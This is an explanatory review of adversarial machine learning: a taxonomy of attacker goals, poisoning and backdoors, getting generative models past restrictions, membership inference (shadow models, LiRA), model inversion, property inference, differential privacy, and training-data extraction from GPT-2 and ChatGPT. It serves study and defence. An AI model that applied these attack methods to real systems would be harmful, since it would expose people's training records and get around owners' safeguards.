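# The goals of attacks on machine learning: stealing data, copying models, and effects that spread across applications

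## What attackers want from a machine-learning system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of ways to resist them. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, and the attacks exploit this. An attacker feeds the system chosen data, or sends it chosen inputs and watches the answers, to cause a wrong decision, break the service or extract a secret. The closest thing the field has to a common vocabulary is in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They classify attacks along several dimensions, organised around the attacker's goal, and leave ordinary break-ins to traditional computer security. Copying a model from a hacked server counts as an ordinary break-in because the same method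 would have yielded any other file on the machine.

### A malware classifier and its parts

Suppose a company sells software that decides whether a program is malicious. The company starts with a large collection of programs, each labeled malware or benign. A model works on numbers, so the company reduces each program to a list of features, such as its length, the system functions it calls and the text strings it contains. The model is a function that takes those features and returns an output, in this case the probability that the program is malicious. The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, and training searches for weights that make the outputs agree with the labels.

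Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write this search as a minimisation. Out of a class of candidate functions f, the training procedure picks the one with the smallest value of

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The sum runs over the training examples. For each one, x stands for the features, y for the true label and ℓ(y, f(x)) for the loss, a penalty for getting that example wrong. The term ρ(f) penalises needlessly complicated functions, and λ sets the balance between the two penalties. The formula is useful only under the assumption that future programs will come from the same distribution as the training set. Otherwise, a small total loss on old files doesn't guarantee a small loss on new ones. Malware authors have a strong incentive to make future files different, and some can also get files into the training set. Barreno and colleagues see learning when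 an opponent can break this assumption as the core of the security problem.

After training, the weights stay fixed and the model scores new files. Each file that someone submits is a query. The product compares the score with a threshold and either blocks the file or lets it run. It can mistakenly let malware through (a false negative) or block a harmless program (a false positive). Malware changes, so the company will probably retrain the model from time to time, and the new training data may include earlier queries.

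In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the file and leaves the model alone. They add or rearrange material, without affecting what the program does, until the score drops below the threshold. The altered file is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed to make a model err. It must still run, which limits what the attacker can change. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods from fields such as image recognition tend to produce impossible examples when researchers apply them directly to security data.

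Poisoning happens earlier and targets the training data or the training process. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2018), a survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, reports a theoretical result from Kearns that no learning algorithm can hold its error rate to ε if an attacker can corrupt more than a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the training examples. For a classifier that must be right 90 percent of the time, ε is 0.1 and the limit is about 9 percent. This assumes the attacker picks the most damaging corruption. Less careful poisoning has to corrupt far more of the data. In experiments by Biggio described in the survey, an attacker who swapped labels at random had to swap about 40 percent of them to degrade a common type of classifier. Attackers often can't realistically control the labels, either. Malware authors can submit files to the platforms where security firms share samples, but antivirus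 signatures or other outside tools assign the labels.

An attacker's knowledge of a system matters as much as their control over it. With black-box access, attackers see only inputs and outputs, such as whether the product blocks a file they submit. With white-box access, they also know the model's weights and design, so they can calculate which change to a file would lower its score fastest. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. This may slightly understate the white-box threat, because companies compress models and ship them to phones, where, as Papernot and colleagues point out, reverse engineering may recover the weights. The same is presumably true of a malware classifier that runs on a customer's own computer.

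Gray-box access falls between white-box and black-box access. For example, an attacker might know which features the classifier reads but not its weights. The NIST taxonomy reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, while Papernot and colleagues apply it to any attacker with some inside information about the model or its original data. A white-box result in one paper can therefore be a gray-box result in another, so it helps to check the threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

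### Four goals

Vassilev and colleagues list three goals of attacks on any machine-learning system, and a fourth for attacks on generative systems, which produce text, images or other content.

An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. For example, an attacker can poison a malware classifier until it blocks half the programs in an office, and the office will switch the product off. Attackers can also cause a breakdown without tampering with the training data. In an energy-latency attack, they only need to submit queries that make a model use far more time and electricity than usual.

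An integrity violation makes the system work against its intended purpose and give the output the attacker wants. Evasion does this to a trained model, typically one file at a time. Poisoning can do it by tampering with the training data. In targeted poisoning, the attacker changes the verdict on a few chosen files. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker trains the model to react to a pattern, such as a particular string of bytes, so that any later file containing it passes as benign. A backdoor is demanding because the attacker must influence both the training data and the files the model sees afterwards.

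A privacy compromise is a leak of restricted or proprietary information, such as information about the training data. If the antivirus company trained on its customers' files, an attacker might want to know whether a given document was among them (membership inference), what share of the files had some sensitive property (property inference), or what a file contained (data reconstruction, or training-data extraction where a generative model repeats what it memorized). An attack that seeks information about the model itself is called model extraction. For generative systems, privacy compromises also include leaks of material that the system can look up while answering, such as a firm's internal documents.

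The fourth goal, misuse enablement, is getting around the technical restrictions that an owner has placed on a generative system, such as those meant to stop it from producing harmful material. This is close to the definition of an integrity violation, because a model that was trained to refuse certain requests is failing to meet its intended objectives when a user gets it to comply. The practical difference seems to be who is harmed. An integrity violation harms people who rely on a wrong output, while misuse gives the attacker the output they asked for and harms other people.

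### How privacy joined the list

Computer security has long grouped threats by whether they affect confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it), integrity (protecting it from improper changes) or availability (keeping systems usable). Three of the NIST goals clearly come from this scheme, with "privacy" replacing "confidentiality". They were applied to machine learning at different times.

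Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, drew up an early taxonomy around an intrusion detection system, which watches network traffic and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. They placed every attack on three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack alters the training, and an exploratory attack leaves the training alone and probes the system or analyses it offline.
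- Specificity: the attacker may care about one particular input, or about any input that will do.
- Security violation: either integrity, where intrusions pass as normal, or availability, where errors pile up until the system is useless.

The third axis has no entry for confidentiality, although Barreno and colleagues discuss information-gathering throughout the paper. They describe probes that map which inputs a system accepts, and they list information hiding among the defences. But they treated what the attacker learned as a means of getting an intrusion through. Their scheme had no place for an attacker who wants the classifier itself, or who wants to know whose traffic it was trained on. That was reasonable for an intrusion detector in 2006, since an outsider gains mostly by getting past it.

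In their longer 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues explained that integrity attacks work through false negatives and availability attacks usually work through false positives. For example, a virus author wants a virus to get past a filter, while an unscrupulous merchant wants a rival shop's filter to mistake customers for intruders and turn them away.

The pairing of error types with attacker goals does not hold for every application. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that controls a login, where a false positive lets a stranger in. They reasonably count this as a failure of integrity. They also observe that availability makes little sense for a model in isolation, only for the system around it. One has to know what the system is for to infer the attacker's goal from the type of error.

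In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), three of whom had worked on the 2006 taxonomy, added privacy as a third violation. They acknowledged that the original taxonomy had not captured it and judged it different in kind from the other two. They defined it as an adversary obtaining information from the learner and so compromising the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. The victims are the people behind the data, so the scheme still has no clear place for a company that loses its model to a competitor.

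In a 2018 survey, Papernot and colleagues started from the classical scheme of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They defined confidentiality with respect to "the model or its data", noting that a model's structure and parameters may be valuable intellectual property, and added privacy as a fourth property. Attacks on confidentiality and attacks on privacy both expose the model or the training data, and in their view the two differ only in the trust model, meaning which parties trust which. The owner of a financial trading system who distrusts its users wants the model kept confidential, while patients who distrust the owner of a medical system, or one another, want their data kept private.

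### One method, several goals

Evasion and poisoning are methods of attack, but people can easily mistake them for motives. Two poisoning experiments by Huang and colleagues show the difference.

One attack on availability targeted SpamBayes, an email filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The attackers sent messages containing a very large number of different words, in one version 90,000 taken from Usenet discussion groups. After the filter trained on these messages as spam, the spam score of every word in them rose, and legitimate mail that used the same words began to land in the spam folder. The initial training set held 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attack was highly effective even when the attackers supplied only a small percentage of the training mail.

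The other target was a detector that learns the normal pattern of traffic across a large network in order to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with traffic. This was an attack on integrity that used the same basic method. During training, the attackers added junk traffic along the route they meant to flood later, so the detector came to treat big swings on that route as normal and then missed the flood. When the attackers raised the amount of junk by 5 or 15 percent a week, the share of missed attacks rose significantly within a few weeks. Increases of 1 or 2 percent a week needed many weeks but were harder to spot.

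Poisoning can also serve the remaining goals. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which poisoning the training data made it easier to infer facts about the dataset as a whole. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites others in which poisoning left a model more exposed to membership inference. For generative systems, the NIST taxonomy lists poisoning among the routes to misuse. The table lists the main routes to each goal.

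| Goal | By way of training | By way of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Poisoning that degrades the model on most inputs | Inputs that drive up computing time and energy |
| Integrity violation | Targeted poisoning, backdoors | Evasion |
| Privacy compromise | Poisoning that makes later inference easier | Membership inference, data reconstruction, model extraction |
| Misuse enablement | Poisoning or further training that weakens restrictions | Inputs that get round restrictions |

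Defenders observe an attacker's methods, such as strange files in the training set or a customer who submits a great many queries. They have to infer the goal, and their guess affects what they should protect next.

Attackers may also pursue one goal as a step toward another. Huang and colleagues suppose that the spammer who ruins a filter with 90,000 words expects users who keep losing legitimate mail to switch the filter off and then see the advertisements. The breakdown of availability is then a step toward the same goal that ordinary spammers pursue by evasion. They add that a business owner might use the same attack to make a competitor miss orders that come in by email, in which case the breakdown is itself the goal. The network attack reverses the spammer's order, since an integrity violation against the detector lets through a flood that takes somebody's service offline.

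Model extraction is the most important case of this ambiguity. A rival antivirus vendor who copies the malware classifier may want to sell the copy or save the cost of building one. A malware author who makes the same copy wants a surrogate on which to test files privately before exposing them to the real product. The two could send the same queries and end up with the same model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, extraction is "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks", because someone who has the weights and the design can move from black-box to white-box methods. They conclude that preventing extraction can also prevent later attacks that depend on that knowledge. This is right, but the protection is limited, because the same taxonomy describes attackers who train several models of their own without querying the target and produce adversarial examples that also work against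 it.

How often attackers extract a model as a step toward another attack, rather than for the model itself, has to be measured, and the word "often" in a taxonomy is not a measurement. The frequency probably differs by product. A copy of a malware filter is most useful to a thief for finding ways to evade the filter. A general-purpose language model is valuable in itself, so a copy of one can easily be the final goal.

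### Does a stolen design belong under privacy?

Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction as a privacy compromise. They divide privacy compromises into data privacy attacks, which reveal information about the training data, and model privacy attacks, which reveal information about the model. They note that traditional security taxonomies would use the term "confidentiality", but researchers in adversarial machine learning have tended to use "privacy" for both kinds of attack. They add in a footnote that a privacy violation in this context means the loss of confidential information about a model, and that further harm to individuals, such as identity theft, may also count as a privacy event of the kind covered by NIST's separate Privacy Framework.

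Data theft and model copying can reasonably be grouped together. Attackers can do either using only queries, and in both cases the harm is that someone gains information. Neither requires the system to make a mistake that its users would notice. One attack can also enable the other. Wang and Luan cite work in which extracting a model made it possible to recover training data. A security team watching for one attack will at least be checking the right logs for the other.

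The argument against grouping membership inference with model extraction is that they have little else in common. Membership inference harms a person, perhaps a patient, who may never have heard of the model, while model extraction harms the firm that paid for it. The firm can put a price on its loss, sue, and choose to accept the risk for the sake of revenue, whereas the patient never chose to take the risk.

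Data theft and model copying also require different defences, which seems the strongest reason to distinguish them. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, which protects against membership inference and data reconstruction. As Vassilev and colleagues note, it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it is designed to protect the training data and not the model. A company can therefore truthfully advertise strong privacy guarantees for a model that competitors could quickly copy.

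Wang and Luan avoid the problem by classifying attacks by the direction in which influence or information flows between data and models, rather than by goal. Poisoning runs from data to model. Membership inference, model inversion (the reconstruction of typical or hidden features of the training data) and training-data extraction run from model to data. Model extraction is the only attack in the model-to-model class. A fourth class, from data to data, includes attacks such as removing a watermark from an image.

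This classification handles design theft more cleanly than NIST's does. But it puts poisoning in the same class as attempts to get past a generative model's restrictions during use, although the people behind them need different access and usually want different things. The class also doesn't separate poisoners who want the system to collapse from those who want it to make a single exception that goes unnoticed. The NIST goals are better for working out what attackers want, provided that one reads "privacy" as "confidentiality" and asks each time whose secret it was.

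### Three people who do not look like attackers

The scheme works smoothly when a criminal faces an honest company. It is worth trying on people with a better story.

A woman might alter the photographs she posts online so that a firm that scrapes them into a face database without her agreement will fail to recognise her. Her method is poisoning. Under the NIST definitions, her goal is an integrity violation, because she deliberately interferes with the system so that it misperforms against its intended objectives. But those objectives are the firm's, and she is protecting her own privacy. Papernot and colleagues allow for her situation, because in their account a user may distrust the model's owner, but the only property she violates is still the system's integrity.

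A researcher might get a language model to reproduce passages of a book to prove that the developer trained on it without permission. This is training-data extraction, and therefore a privacy compromise, but it is hard to say whose privacy is compromised. Anyone can buy the book, so the only private fact the extraction could reveal is that the book was in the training set, which the accused developer wanted to keep secret. The NIST definition covers "restricted or proprietary information" without specifying who may restrict it, and here the developer and the copyright holder would each claim to hold the proprietary information. The extraction is also an intermediate goal, and the taxonomy doesn't include the final one, which is to win a lawsuit or an argument.

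A competitor pays for access to a model, collects its answers and trains a cheaper model on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is common and lawful when the parties agree. Whether the competitor's version counts as model extraction depends on the definition. The NIST glossary defines extraction as obtaining details of the architecture or parameters, and the competitor may have gained the model's abilities without learning either. Misuse enablement doesn't fit well either, because that goal concerns technical restrictions, and a clause in the terms of service is not a technical restriction. Wang and Luan's definition covers the case more easily because it includes replicating a proprietary model through queries and is less specific about what the competitor must obtain.

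In all three cases, the classification describes what someone did to a system from the standpoint of whoever runs it. Barreno and colleagues say outright that they take the defender's point of view. To simplify their explanation, they also assume that every loss to the defender brings the attacker a similar benefit, which reduces the contest to two directly opposed sides. That assumption causes few problems for a spam filter, but it leaves out the people in the face database and the writers whose work is in the training set, who are harmed whichever side wins.

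In this literature, "attack" is a technical word that does not imply the attacker is in the wrong. Whether the woman, the researcher or the competitor is in the right depends on consent, contracts and local law, which a list of goals does not cover. The list also does not show how bad an attack is, since exposing one forgotten customer file and exposing ten thousand patient records are both privacy compromises. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable, because they consider it too dependent on the application, and they state that their document sets no legal standard. Papernot and colleagues likewise decline to say which trust models are good, a task they call "likely impossible".

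## Inferring facts about the people in the training data

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 10,000 patients at its addiction clinic. Each record lists a patient's age, postcode, diagnoses and prescriptions, with a label for whether the patient relapsed within a year. The model takes a record and returns a probability of relapse, and the hospital lets doctors elsewhere query it. The hospital doesn't share the records themselves, but someone who can query the model may still learn about them in four ways.

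- Membership inference: the attacker has a copy of Anna's record, perhaps from an insurer, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If it was, Anna attended the addiction clinic.
- Attribute inference: the attacker knows part of Anna's record and uses the model to fill in a missing field, such as whether she has hepatitis C.
- Property inference: the attacker wants a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients who were homeless. This exposes the hospital more than it exposes Anna.
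- Model inversion: the attacker works backwards from the model's outputs to the inputs that would produce them, and gets a picture of the typical patient whom the model expects to relapse.

The terms overlap in practice. For example, the attack in the study that introduced model inversion predicted a missing genetic marker for individual patients, which is attribute inference by the definition above.

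### Shadow models

Vassilev and colleagues trace membership inference to genetics, where Homer showed how to attack statistics computed from a pool of genomes. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied membership inference to trained models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Training reduces a model's loss on its training examples, so the model often answers more confidently on those examples than on new ones. The attacker has to recognise this difference without knowing what was in the training set. Shokri and colleagues solved this problem with a five-step attack that uses imitations of the target, called shadow models, whose training sets they knew.

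1. Collect data that resembles the target's training data. The attacker can generate it from population statistics, use a noisy version of the real data, or get it from the target itself by altering random records until the target classifies them with high confidence.
2. Train several shadow models on different samples of this data, with the same algorithm as the target. If the algorithm is secret, use the same commercial training service.
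3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of other records. Label the first set of outputs "in" and the second "out".
4. Train an attack model to tell the two sets of outputs apart.
5. Query the target with Anna's record and pass the output to the attack model.

Shokri and colleagues tried this on models they built with Google's and Amazon's training services, without knowing which algorithms the services used. On models trained with 10,000 shopping histories, the attack had a median accuracy of 94 percent against Google and 74 percent against Amazon, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. When they trained the shadow models only on synthetic data, the attack still reached 90 percent against Google.

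They also attacked a Google-trained model that predicted which of 100 procedures a Texas hospital patient had undergone. For half of the procedures, more than 70 percent of the records the attack identified as members of the training data were members. For over 20 procedures, more than 85 percent were.

The targets were fairly easy to attack. The hospital model was correct on 66 percent of its training records but only 51 percent of new ones, and one of the image classifiers was correct on only 20 percent of new images. A gap between accuracy on training data and on new data is called overfitting, and it makes training records easier to distinguish from other records. Shokri and colleagues found that overfitting was a common cause of the leak but not the only one.

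The shadow models may also have contributed less than they seemed to. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) tested an attack that classifies a record as part of the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. Its accuracy was surprisingly close to that of the attack using shadow models.

### Why a low false-positive rate matters

Shokri and colleagues tested their attack on equal numbers of members and non-members. In a real attack, the proportion of members will rarely be that high. Suppose the hospital serves a city of 1,000,000 people, 10,000 of whom are in the training data, and an attacker has a record for everyone in the city.

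An attack with a true-positive rate of 60 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent identifies 6,000 of the 10,000 patients. It also wrongly flags 99,000 of the other 990,000 people, so only about 6 percent of its positive results are correct. An attack with a true-positive rate of 5 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent identifies only 500 patients, but it wrongly flags only 990 people, so about 34 percent of its positive results are correct.

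The difference comes from the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, which is 6 for the first attack and 50 for the second. Before either attack, the odds that a random resident is in the data are 1 to 99, and an accusation multiplies those odds by this ratio. The second attack finds a twelfth as many patients, but a blackmailer would much prefer it because its accusations are more likely to be correct.

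In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that average accuracy is the wrong way to measure attacks that guess whether a user's data was in the training set. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about 0.1 percent of users and guesses at random about the rest, while the other is right 50.05 percent of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

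Something similar happens with real attacks. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, and held out another 25,000 as non-members. The loss threshold classified about 60 percent of the photographs correctly overall. But among the 1 percent with the lowest loss, which the attack treats as the most likely members, only 48 percent of its guesses were correct. Among the 1 percent with the highest loss, all of its non-member guesses were correct. An attacker could therefore use it to rule out that certain people had attended the clinic, but not to identify those who had.

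### The likelihood-ratio attack

The loss threshold fails because some examples are easy for any model. If Ben's record points plainly to a relapse, a model will predict it correctly whether or not it was trained on his record, so the attacker can't tell from his low loss whether he was in the training data. The attacker has to compare the model's confidence on Ben's record with other models' confidence on the same record.

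The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues does this. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that half of the models see the target record and half do not. Each model's output for the record is p, the probability that it assigns to the correct label. Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, so the attacker spreads them out with

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

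which gives values that roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker works out the mean μ and variance σ² of these values, once for the models that saw the record and once for those that did not. Then they query the real target and compute

Λ = N(φ(p); μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ(p); μ_out, σ²_out)

where N is the height of the bell curve at the observed value. A large Λ means that the target behaves like a model that saw the record, and the attacker makes an accusation when Λ is above some threshold.

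Suppose the hospital's model gives the correct label a probability of 96 percent for both Anna and Ben. Then φ(p) is 3.2 for each, and a loss threshold would classify them the same way. For Anna, φ(p) averages 3 across the shadow models trained on her record and 1 across the others. With a variance of 1 in each group, Λ is about 11, which is decent evidence that she was a patient. For Ben, the averages are 3.4 and 3, so Λ is 1 and the attacker learns nothing about whether he was a patient.

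By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test has a higher true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates this test, because it reduces the whole model to a single number and assumes that the losses follow a bell curve. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that LiRA may be suboptimal when they do not.

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on the same CIFAR-10 models, using 256 shadow models. One of the earlier attacks, by Long, makes confident guesses only about unusual examples.

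| Attack | Average accuracy | True positives at 0.1% false positives | True positives at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models of Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Long's attack on outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

By average accuracy, LiRA is a modest improvement and Long's attack is the worst of the four. But the last column is alarming, because if the hospital's model leaked as much as these image classifiers, an attacker could identify 220 patients in the city while wrongly accusing about 10 people, and 96 percent of the accusations would be correct. The classifiers labeled about nine in ten new photographs correctly, so they were not badly overfitted.

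The attack is demanding because the attacker needs the complete record, its correct label and a supply of similar data. Computing power is a smaller obstacle for models of this size. Each CIFAR-10 shadow model took six minutes to train, so 256 of them take about a day on one machine, and the attacker can reuse them for every target record. Carlini and colleagues describe a version that needs less computation, in which the attacker trains the shadow models in advance, without the target records, and loses at most a fifth of the true positives at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

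### Membership inference on language models

Training even one large language model is expensive, and LiRA needs dozens or hundreds, so for years researchers relied on weaker attacks that need no shadow models. Several papers reported good results, but they took their non-members from text written after the model's training cutoff, so an attack could succeed by telling new text from old. When researchers drew members and non-members from the same source, the attacks often did little better than guessing.

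This could have meant that the attacks were poor or that language models leak little about membership. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the strong attack, LiRA, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and used 128 shadow models per target.

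The paper's main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For models trained in the usual way, with a single pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It also did not rise steadily with model size, since it was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest.

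Carlini and colleagues argue that an AUC is an average and could hide a few badly exposed records. Hayes and colleagues also report on the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for a model with 140 million parameters, and 713 of those were members. Since members made up half of the pool, a top ranking multiplies the odds of membership by only about 2.5. In the city of a million, even these top-ranked accusations would be right less than 3 percent of the time. For many texts, the verdict could also flip with the random order in which the model saw its training data.

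This is more reassuring for someone whose blog post was one of billions of pages in a training set than for the clinic's patients. Repeated passes over the same data made the models leak more. Ten passes raised the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. Larger models were also easier to attack when the amount of data was held fixed. If a hospital adapted a large language model using several passes over a few thousand patient notes, the training would probably be closer to these conditions than to ordinary web-scale training. Hayes and colleagues did not test that case, and their largest model is small by current standards.

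They also found no correlation between how easily LiRA could identify a text and how easily they could get the model to reproduce it, so neither attack is a good proxy for the other. Wang and Luan's 2026 survey still cites earlier work that treats extracting training data as an extension of membership inference.

The basic method has changed little since. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes LiRA as the state of the art for attackers who can train enough shadow models.

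### Model inversion, and whether it is a leak

Warfarin is a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on a patient's genes. In *Privacy in pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied models that recommend a dose from a patient's genotype and background. They showed that an attacker with the model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers.

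*Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* describes the method as a search for the input that best explains a known output. The attacker fills in what they know about the patient, tries each possible value of the marker, and scores each value by how closely the dose the model predicts matches the actual dose and by how common the value is. If only one common variant would explain an unusually low dose, the patient probably has it.

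Shokri and colleagues object that this may not be a privacy breach by the model. Suppose training uncovers a strong correlation between a visible trait and a genetic risk. The correlation is a scientific fact about the population, and anyone can use it to make inferences about people whose records the model's builders never saw. A useful model must capture such patterns, so its builders can't prevent these inferences by leaving anyone's record out of the training data. Shokri and colleagues prefer to ask what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

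The objection seems right about what the model leaks, though it would not reassure a patient whose genes a stranger had guessed. One could test the objection by running the attack on patients inside and outside the training data. If the attack works equally well on both groups, the model has revealed a pattern in the population and nothing specific to its training records.

A second study, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), is harder to dismiss in this way. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked models that return a confidence value with each answer. They used one model to estimate whether a survey respondent had admitted to cheating on a partner. They also recovered recognisable images of people from a face recognition model, given only a name and access to the model.

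Inversion recovers what is typical of a class, and in a face recognition model each class is one person. What is typical of the class is therefore that person's face, even if the image matches no particular training photograph. (Rebuilding a face from the template that a recognition system stores is a separate attack.)

Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding the confidence values could stop such attacks with almost no loss of usefulness. But rounding isn't a general defence against inference, because some membership attacks described by Vassilev and colleagues need only the predicted label.

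### Facts about the whole dataset

In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013), Ateniese, Felici and colleagues introduced property inference. They trained a meta-classifier, a model that takes other models as input, to recover statistical information about those models' training sets. In the hospital's case, an attacker could train many imitation models, some on data with many homeless patients and some on data with few, and train the meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart. The attacker would then apply it to the hospital's model.

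Ateniese and colleagues envisioned a vendor using the attack for commercial espionage, either to learn trade secrets from a competitor's product or to build a better classifier. Their attack required full access to the model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, later versions need only queries, and one of them can recover the exact fraction of the training data that belongs to a chosen group. These attacks can also reveal facts that aren't about people. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on bitcoin logs that could reveal whether the machines that produced the logs had been patched against two well-known hardware flaws.

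### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the main defence against membership inference, and it comes with a proof. It requires that a training procedure produce almost the same range of models whether or not any one record is in the data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

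Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which the main guarantee fails.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain Anna's record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to call her a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

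true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This holds however much computing power the attacker has. If δ is negligible, an accusation can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. With ε = 1 that factor is 2.7, so fewer than 3 percent of accusations in the city of a million can be correct. With ε = 2, at most about 7 percent can be correct. With ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000 and up to 97 percent can be correct, so the guarantee rules out very little.

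Organisations often choose large values of ε anyway, because stronger privacy reduces accuracy. The most common private training method, DP-SGD, limits how far any single example can move the weights and adds random noise at each step, which also obscures patterns the model needs. Vassilev and colleagues note that the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, for which e^ε is over 300 million. The real leakage may be far below what such a bound allows. They recommend estimating it through audits, in which an organisation can, for example, plant artificial records in the training data and measure how visibly they show up in the model's output.

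In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues found that differential privacy could prevent their inversion attack, but the loss of accuracy created too high a risk of harm to patients from bad doses. One would expect this if the attack relies on a population pattern. The model is medically useful because it captures the link between genes and dose, so noise strong enough to hide that link from an attacker also hides it from the doctor.

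Developers have begun to train language models this way from the start. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2, and said it was about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not each person. Someone whose information appears in many sequences gets weaker protection, so a hospital that wanted to protect Anna would have to count all her notes as one record.

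Even with differential privacy, an attacker could still learn facts about a hospital's patients as a group. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers in which differential privacy failed to stop property inference. The share of homeless patients, for example, barely changes when one record is removed, so a guarantee about single records does little to hide it.

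## Recovering the training data itself

Suppose the hospital also adapts a language model to its patient notes to help doctors draft letters. A doctor types Anna's name and the date of her appointment, and the model completes the sentence word for word from Anna's note. An attacker could use the same prompt to extract the record without already having it, unlike in membership inference.

A model that has memorized a particular training example has stored it and is unusually likely to reproduce it. Training-data extraction means getting the model to output what it has memorized.

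### The probability of a passage

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability that it produces a whole passage y of T tokens after a prompt x is the product of the separate probabilities:

Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Differences in per-token probability compound over a long passage. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 50 percent, it will produce 50 correct tokens in a row about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. At 96 percent, it will do so about once in eight. Ordinary prose has many points where several words would fit, so a long run of near-certain predictions suggests that the model was trained on that very passage.

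*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. A researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 (about 38 English words) as a prompt, and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. The model usually runs with greedy decoding, always outputting its most probable next token, so each passage either passes or fails.

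The greedy test gives only a pass or a fail, so it can miss text that a model has memorized. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, prompted Llama 1 13B, an older Meta model, with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3 percent, so a user who sampled normally would get Fitzgerald's words about one time in seven. The passage still failed the greedy test, because greedy decoding produced a slightly different wording with a probability of 14.8 percent. Together, the exact continuation and two close variants had a probability of 36 percent. Developers use the greedy test in the reports they publish with new models, so those reports probably understate how much the models have memorized.

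### From GPT-2 to whole novels

The standard test suits a developer who already has the training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, did not start with that data. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web pages, and ranked them with six membership inference measures. One measure compared how probable a sample was under GPT-2 and under a smaller model. They then checked 1,800 of the highest-ranked samples with OpenAI's help. Of these, 604 were memorized training text, and one contained a person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and postal address.

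ChatGPT was harder to test because OpenAI had trained it to hold conversations, and a chatbot given half a paragraph tends to reply to it instead of finishing it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got around this and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. Because they had no access to the training data, they counted a passage only if it was at least 50 tokens long and exactly matched text in a large collection that OpenAI had probably used. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the longest passage was slightly over 4,000 characters.

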